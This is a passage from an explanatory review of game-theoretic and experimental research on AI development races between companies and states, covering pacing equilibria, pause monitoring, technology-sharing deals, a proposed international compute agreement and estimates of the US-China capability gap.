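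Only some forms of inequality change Tan's result. If a catastrophe harmed one player more than the other, the term would still cancel, because each player compares its own two payoffs and its own loss appears in both. Unequal safety does change the result, because a player that believes its AI is safer than the rival's has an extra reason to deploy first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it equals *D* times the difference in safety. If a player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's 70%, then with *I* = 1 and *D* = 10 it would rather go first at any positive value of *V*. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The same formula implies that a player that thought the rival's AI was safer would become more willing to wait as *D* grew.

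### A race in which rivals can slow down

The risk of disaster can deter rivals from racing even after a race has begun, if they can adjust their speed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontrunner's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) depends on how far the frontrunner is above the threshold, and not on the laggard's capability.

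Each firm's profit rises at a rate α as its own capability grows, and falls at a smaller rate β as its rival's grows. A firm can avoid all danger by staying on the threshold and developing at speed *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

Under the pacing strategy, the laggard races until it catches up. The frontrunner can choose to slow down at once, race a little further before waiting, or never wait if safety is too far behind. Once the firms are level, they move along the threshold together. If they are slightly above it, they pause until the threshold reaches them, and if they are far above it, they keep racing.

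Whether firms follow this strategy depends on the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the real, changing one. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

| Effective hazard | Can both firms racing be an equilibrium? | Can pacing be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
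| Above (1 − *g*)α | No | Yes |

These results apply to firms that respond only to current capabilities and the current threshold. The cutoffs come from the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing from 1 to *g*. If both firms slow down, each loses growth from its own development but gains from the rival's slower progress, so its profits grow more slowly by (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − *g*)α. In the middle region, the danger is great enough to justify slowing down together but not alone, as in the outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Trust.

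Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with a frontrunner on the threshold at capability 0.20 and a laggard at 0.10. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the laggard will race forever, a frontrunner that paces until the laggard catches up and then races again earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Slowing down reduces the danger only briefly, and the frontrunner loses its lead. But if the laggard will pace after catching up, the same slowdown earns about 0.370 by their formulas, so the frontrunner should wait.

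In this example, the bigger the frontrunner's lead, the less attractive it is to wait for the laggard to pace. Even if the laggard will eventually pace, the frontrunner does better by pacing at once than by racing forever only if its lead is below about 0.29. With a larger lead, the laggard would gain on it for too long before both firms were pacing. Above the upper cutoff, pacing beats racing forever whatever the size of the lead.

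The opposite happens in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where a larger gap makes the frontrunner more willing to pause. Their frontrunner keeps most of its advantage when it pauses, and at a gap of 0.2 it still has a 62% chance of beating a racing laggard. Fudenberg and Koh's frontrunner loses its entire lead if it pauses, because the race has no finish line and the laggard keeps going until the firms are level. Whether a frontrunner is willing to pause therefore depends on how much of its lead it would keep.

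### Hidden progress and the time to respond

AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay between developing a model and deploying it. Rivals see a model only when it is deployed, which is also when its profits and danger begin. A firm that secretly races during a delay of length *L* gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can react, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

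With hidden AI models, a low hazard still rules out pacing, and a high hazard can sustain it however long the delay is. If the hazard is intermediate and never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With the profit and speed values from the example above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest delay that still permits pacing is about 0.61 in the model's arbitrary time units, which allows a secret lead of about 0.30. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the delay.

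Openness is less helpful in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Teams choose their precautions only once, so a leading team that learns a rival is close has a reason to take fewer precautions and no chance to negotiate or retaliate. Information helps in the newer model because firms can use it to respond to a rival that speeds up.

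Seeing what a rival does can also help firms stop altogether. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two equal firms can stop developing but can never restart. When the danger is high, each wants to stop only if the other does. If each sees immediately when its rival stops, the race always ends by the point at which a firm would stop if its rival already had. If firms learn this slowly enough, racing until disaster strikes also becomes an equilibrium. If they also have little trust that their rival is rational, racing until disaster is the only equilibrium. Tan's pessimistic outcome therefore reappears only when firms cannot see or trust each other well enough.

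*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how quickly countries would have to respond if one of them broke a pause. In its example, the laggard is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a frontrunner that has halted. About 81% of the laggard's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the frontrunner, and this source runs out as the gap closes.

Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a laggard that broke it later would catch up faster. Catching up would take 8.6 months if the laggard broke the pause after one year, and 5.7 months if it did so after two. Inspectors must look harder as the time to respond shrinks. Once catching up takes less than about 6.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. In the example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause.

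The agreement is more fragile when the countries are more alike. A laggard six months behind but with as much computing power as the frontrunner could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which under the same payoffs would cost too much from the first day. Gan assumes those payoffs rather than estimating them, so the months are only illustrative. The conclusion still fits the worked example above, in which parity makes a joint pause vulnerable to mutual suspicion, but Gan gives a different reason, which is that a close rival can turn a secret advance into a lead before anyone can react.

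### How people behave when ahead or behind

Evidence on how people respond to being ahead or behind is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which paid more and moved them 1.5 steps. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

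Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not detectably change how often people chose unsafe development. This resembles Tan's result, but the same mechanism cannot explain it, because the risk here was private and so did not cancel out. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one.

Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, as in Subversion. The evidence is weak, partly because Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan this analysis in advance. After both players had chosen safe development, the effect of being ahead was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it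 again.

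## Applying the rich-and-poor result to AI powers

No published study appears to have replaced the rich and poor countries in the 2014 model with AI powers. The nearest work is a model of an AI race, which also uses evolutionary game theory and shares an author, Francisco Santos, with the 2014 climate paper.

### Evolutionary models of an AI race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers must complete a fixed number of steps to win a large prize. At each step, a developer either follows safety procedures, which takes time and money, or ignores them and moves faster by a factor of *s*. Developers who finish together split the prize. One that always ignores safety loses everything with probability *p*, and one that ignores it half the time faces half that risk.

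When the goal is close, the prize is worth more than anything developers earn along the way. The table shows the average prize per step when unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. A safe developer that won the whole prize would earn 1 per step.

| Own choice and rival's choice | Payoff at 60% risk | Payoff at 90% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 0.60 | 0.15 |
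| Both unsafe | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 0 | 0 |

At 60% risk this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 90% it becomes a coordination game, like the collective-risk game at high risk.

Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% here. But safe behaviour spreads by copying only if it earns more in a population split evenly between the two behaviours, which requires *p* above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off, and for short races Han and colleagues see a need for regulation only in this range. When the goal is distant, earnings at each step matter more than the prize, and at low risk the population can become too cautious for its own good.

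The setback in this model affects only the developer that took the risk, but Han and colleagues report that the results do not change when the racers share it. All developers in the model are equally capable.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) gave developers unequal numbers of connections but equal capability. Each developer races against its neighbours in a network and copies only them. Little changed on a regular grid, but on networks where a few hubs have far more connections than everyone else, unsafe development became much rarer in short races. This is probably because a hub's neighbours tend to copy it. At 50% risk, a safe hub with safe neighbours earns 0.5 from each race, compared with 0.375 for an unsafe hub with unsafe neighbours.

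Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers always choose safety, starting with the best connected. These developers, the AI counterpart of unconditional contributors, drew many others towards safety. In long races, converting only the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough. The benefit of unequal connections almost vanished when the researchers divided each player's payoff by its number of neighbours, so this benefit, like the 2014 result, depends on players comparing absolute payoffs.

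Later work has not filled the gap. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model to explain their experiment. Its players always play safe, always play unsafe, or start with one of these moves and then copy the rival's last move. None of these strategies depends on whether the player is ahead or behind. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (2022) does put unequal players into a collective-risk game, but the players are AI agents that learn by trial and error. When their risks differed widely, the agents at high risk contributed more, those at low risk contributed less, and groups met the target less often.

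### Matching the parts

In the 2014 model, a player's endowment sets both how much it can contribute and how much it can lose. Among AI powers, capability determines how much each can reduce the danger by holding back, but a country with no advanced AI may have just as much to lose in a catastrophe. The 2014 model has no player that can contribute little but lose a lot.

A contribution could be either slower development or safety work. Safety research is closer to a payment into a common account, because rivals can use the results. Slowing down may also let a rival get ahead.

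Homophily would mean that developers copy only others in their own bloc. In the 2014 model, homophily did harm because the poor stopped copying rich contributors. But a laggard that looks to a more successful frontrunner will copy whatever it does, so if the frontrunner is racing, contact between the blocs will spread racing. Similarly, in the forest model by Wisniewski and colleagues, contact with inactive rich people discouraged the poor.

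Unconditional contributors correspond to states or companies that restrain themselves whatever their rivals do. They helped most when they were poor in the 2014 model, and when many others competed with them and watched them in the network model. The network result seems the better guide to AI, where a few prominent companies attract most of the attention. But in both models these players stay in the game no matter how little they earn, whereas a company that falls far behind may lose its customers and investors.

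### The cost of falling behind

A contributor in the 2014 model gives up a tenth of its endowment and loses nothing more if a free rider ends up richer. But a developer that slows down in an AI race may also lose the prize. In the model by Han and colleagues, for example, a safe developer never beats an unsafe one.

Even a small penalty of this kind would undo the climate result. At 20% risk, a rich player in the 2014 model can expect to save at most 19% of its endowment by contributing, at a cost of 10%. If contributing also meant a loss of position worth 9% of the endowment, no rich player would gain by contributing. At 30% risk, the loss would have to be 18% to have the same effect.

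The penalty will be smaller for a frontrunner that can pause without losing its lead. Models of competition between AI rivals differ on how often that is possible.

### When one developer can cause the disaster

Climate contributions add up, so two rich players can meet a group's target while the other four pay nothing. Restraint in AI may not work this way. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be a disaster for everyone, five developers achieve little by stopping while a sixth carries on.

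In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses two versions of this problem. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. A player who starts gains 1 and causes expected damage of *r* to both players.

If the damage from two such processes adds up, starting is worth 1 − *r* to a player whatever the other does, so both start when *r* is below 1 and neither starts when it is above 1. When *r* is between 0.5 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because both players start but both would be better off if neither did.

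The result changes if such processes either always end in disaster or never do, because a second process then adds no damage. Once one player has started a process, the other does better to start one too and collect the benefit. Both players starting is therefore an equilibrium however large *r* is, although neither starting is also an equilibrium when *r* is above 1. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights candles, the other gains nothing by not lighting any.

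Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between these extremes. For example, if a second process adds half as much damage as the first, both players starting one remains an equilibrium until *r* reaches 2.

The rich would lose their special role in the 2014 model if the disaster were of the flammable-house kind, where a group can avert the loss only if all six members contribute. A rich player's contribution would then be decisive no more often than a poor player's. At 20% risk, it would be worth contributing only if about 87% of the population already did.

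The frontrunner can still have a special role if only the most advanced AI is dangerous, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. The frontrunner can then remove the danger by itself, but only until the laggard reaches the same level.

### A handful of players

In the 2014 model, 200 players meet in random groups and copy others who do well. But only a handful of developers work at the frontier of AI, and they face the same rivals every time. In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) criticise the approach of Han and colleagues on these grounds, objecting that it leaves out strategic choice and relies on a kind of natural selection to weed out unsafe developers.

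Some parts of the 2014 model don't make sense for such a small group. A tenth of the poor players was 16, but a tenth of five developers is less than one. If a bloc has only one leading developer, that developer has nobody of its own kind to copy.

A few powers can also watch one another, make offers and threaten to resume racing, all of which the 2014 model leaves out. Copying may better describe how the world's other 190 or so countries would decide whether to join an agreement the leading powers had already made.

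### What a leader can offer a laggard

Stafford and Trager study such offers in a model of two states. The first state to reach an unknown threshold of knowledge gains a transformative AI, which benefits the winner and harms the loser. Smaller discoveries along the way bring immediate benefits, but research by either state can cause accidents that hurt both.

The leader could pay the laggard to stop, but the leader would keep advancing until the laggard was no longer a threat, and would then have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will rejoin the race before the payments end. The leader, expecting that, will stop paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning neither side will make the deal at all. The deal can work if discoveries come slowly enough for the laggard to expect many years of payments.

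Sharing technology avoids the problem. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. The laggard receives tested technology without paying for research, and it can resume racing if the leader stops sharing. In return, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first.

In one example, this deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. With a lead of three or more, the leader is confident enough to keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when small discoveries are fairly valuable and the stakes of the race are high. If small discoveries are worth less, any large enough gap prevents a race, because a distant laggard either accepts the deal or gives up. If small discoveries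 are worth too much, no gap prevents a race.

Lower stakes can make agreement harder. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1, the laggard became willing to accept the deal however large the gap between them, but the leader no longer feared a race enough to offer it.

One historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union at first proposed only a ban on spreading weapons. Other countries objected, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, and the final 1968 text guaranteed them the civilian technology. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, while about 40 could build them. The treaty is only part of the reason, since alliances also discouraged countries from building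 weapons. Some studies also link civilian nuclear assistance to a greater chance that a country will pursue weapons.

A technology-sharing deal of this kind lets the leader keep working towards transformative AI. The deal reduces the danger if each state's accident risk adds to the total, as it does in this model, but not in Conitzer's flammable house, where one state racing alone is as dangerous as two.

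*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the leaders stop too. The draft agreement, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead a coalition through an Executive Council that could admit other powers. It would ban training any AI with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required, and monitor training above 10²². It would also restrict research into more efficient training, because the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year, which would let more and more developers build dangerous AI.

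Countries that joined the agreement could receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure. Those that refused would face export controls on chips, possible sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues want every country to take part because they expect any smaller pause to be short. They estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimated that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps two years. They acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will for the agreement, which would also require the United States to give up its lead.

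### Measuring the gap

China may be too close to the United States for a technology-sharing deal, or too far behind, depending on the measure. The gap is a few months when judged by publicly available models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that the American model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average lag of downloadable models since January 2026 at four months. Neither figure counts models that companies have not released, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

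The gap in computing power is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, or roughly 3% to 12% given the uncertainty in the Horinger estimate. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. These figures compare single sites and companies, not all the computing power each country can use.

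If recent model performance is the better guide to who would win a race, China may be close enough to prefer racing to a deal. If computing power is the better guide, the United States may see too little threat to offer a deal. Even if China lags by three months, it could take longer than that to catch up after an American pause, because the laggard in Gan's example slows down as it runs out of ideas to borrow.
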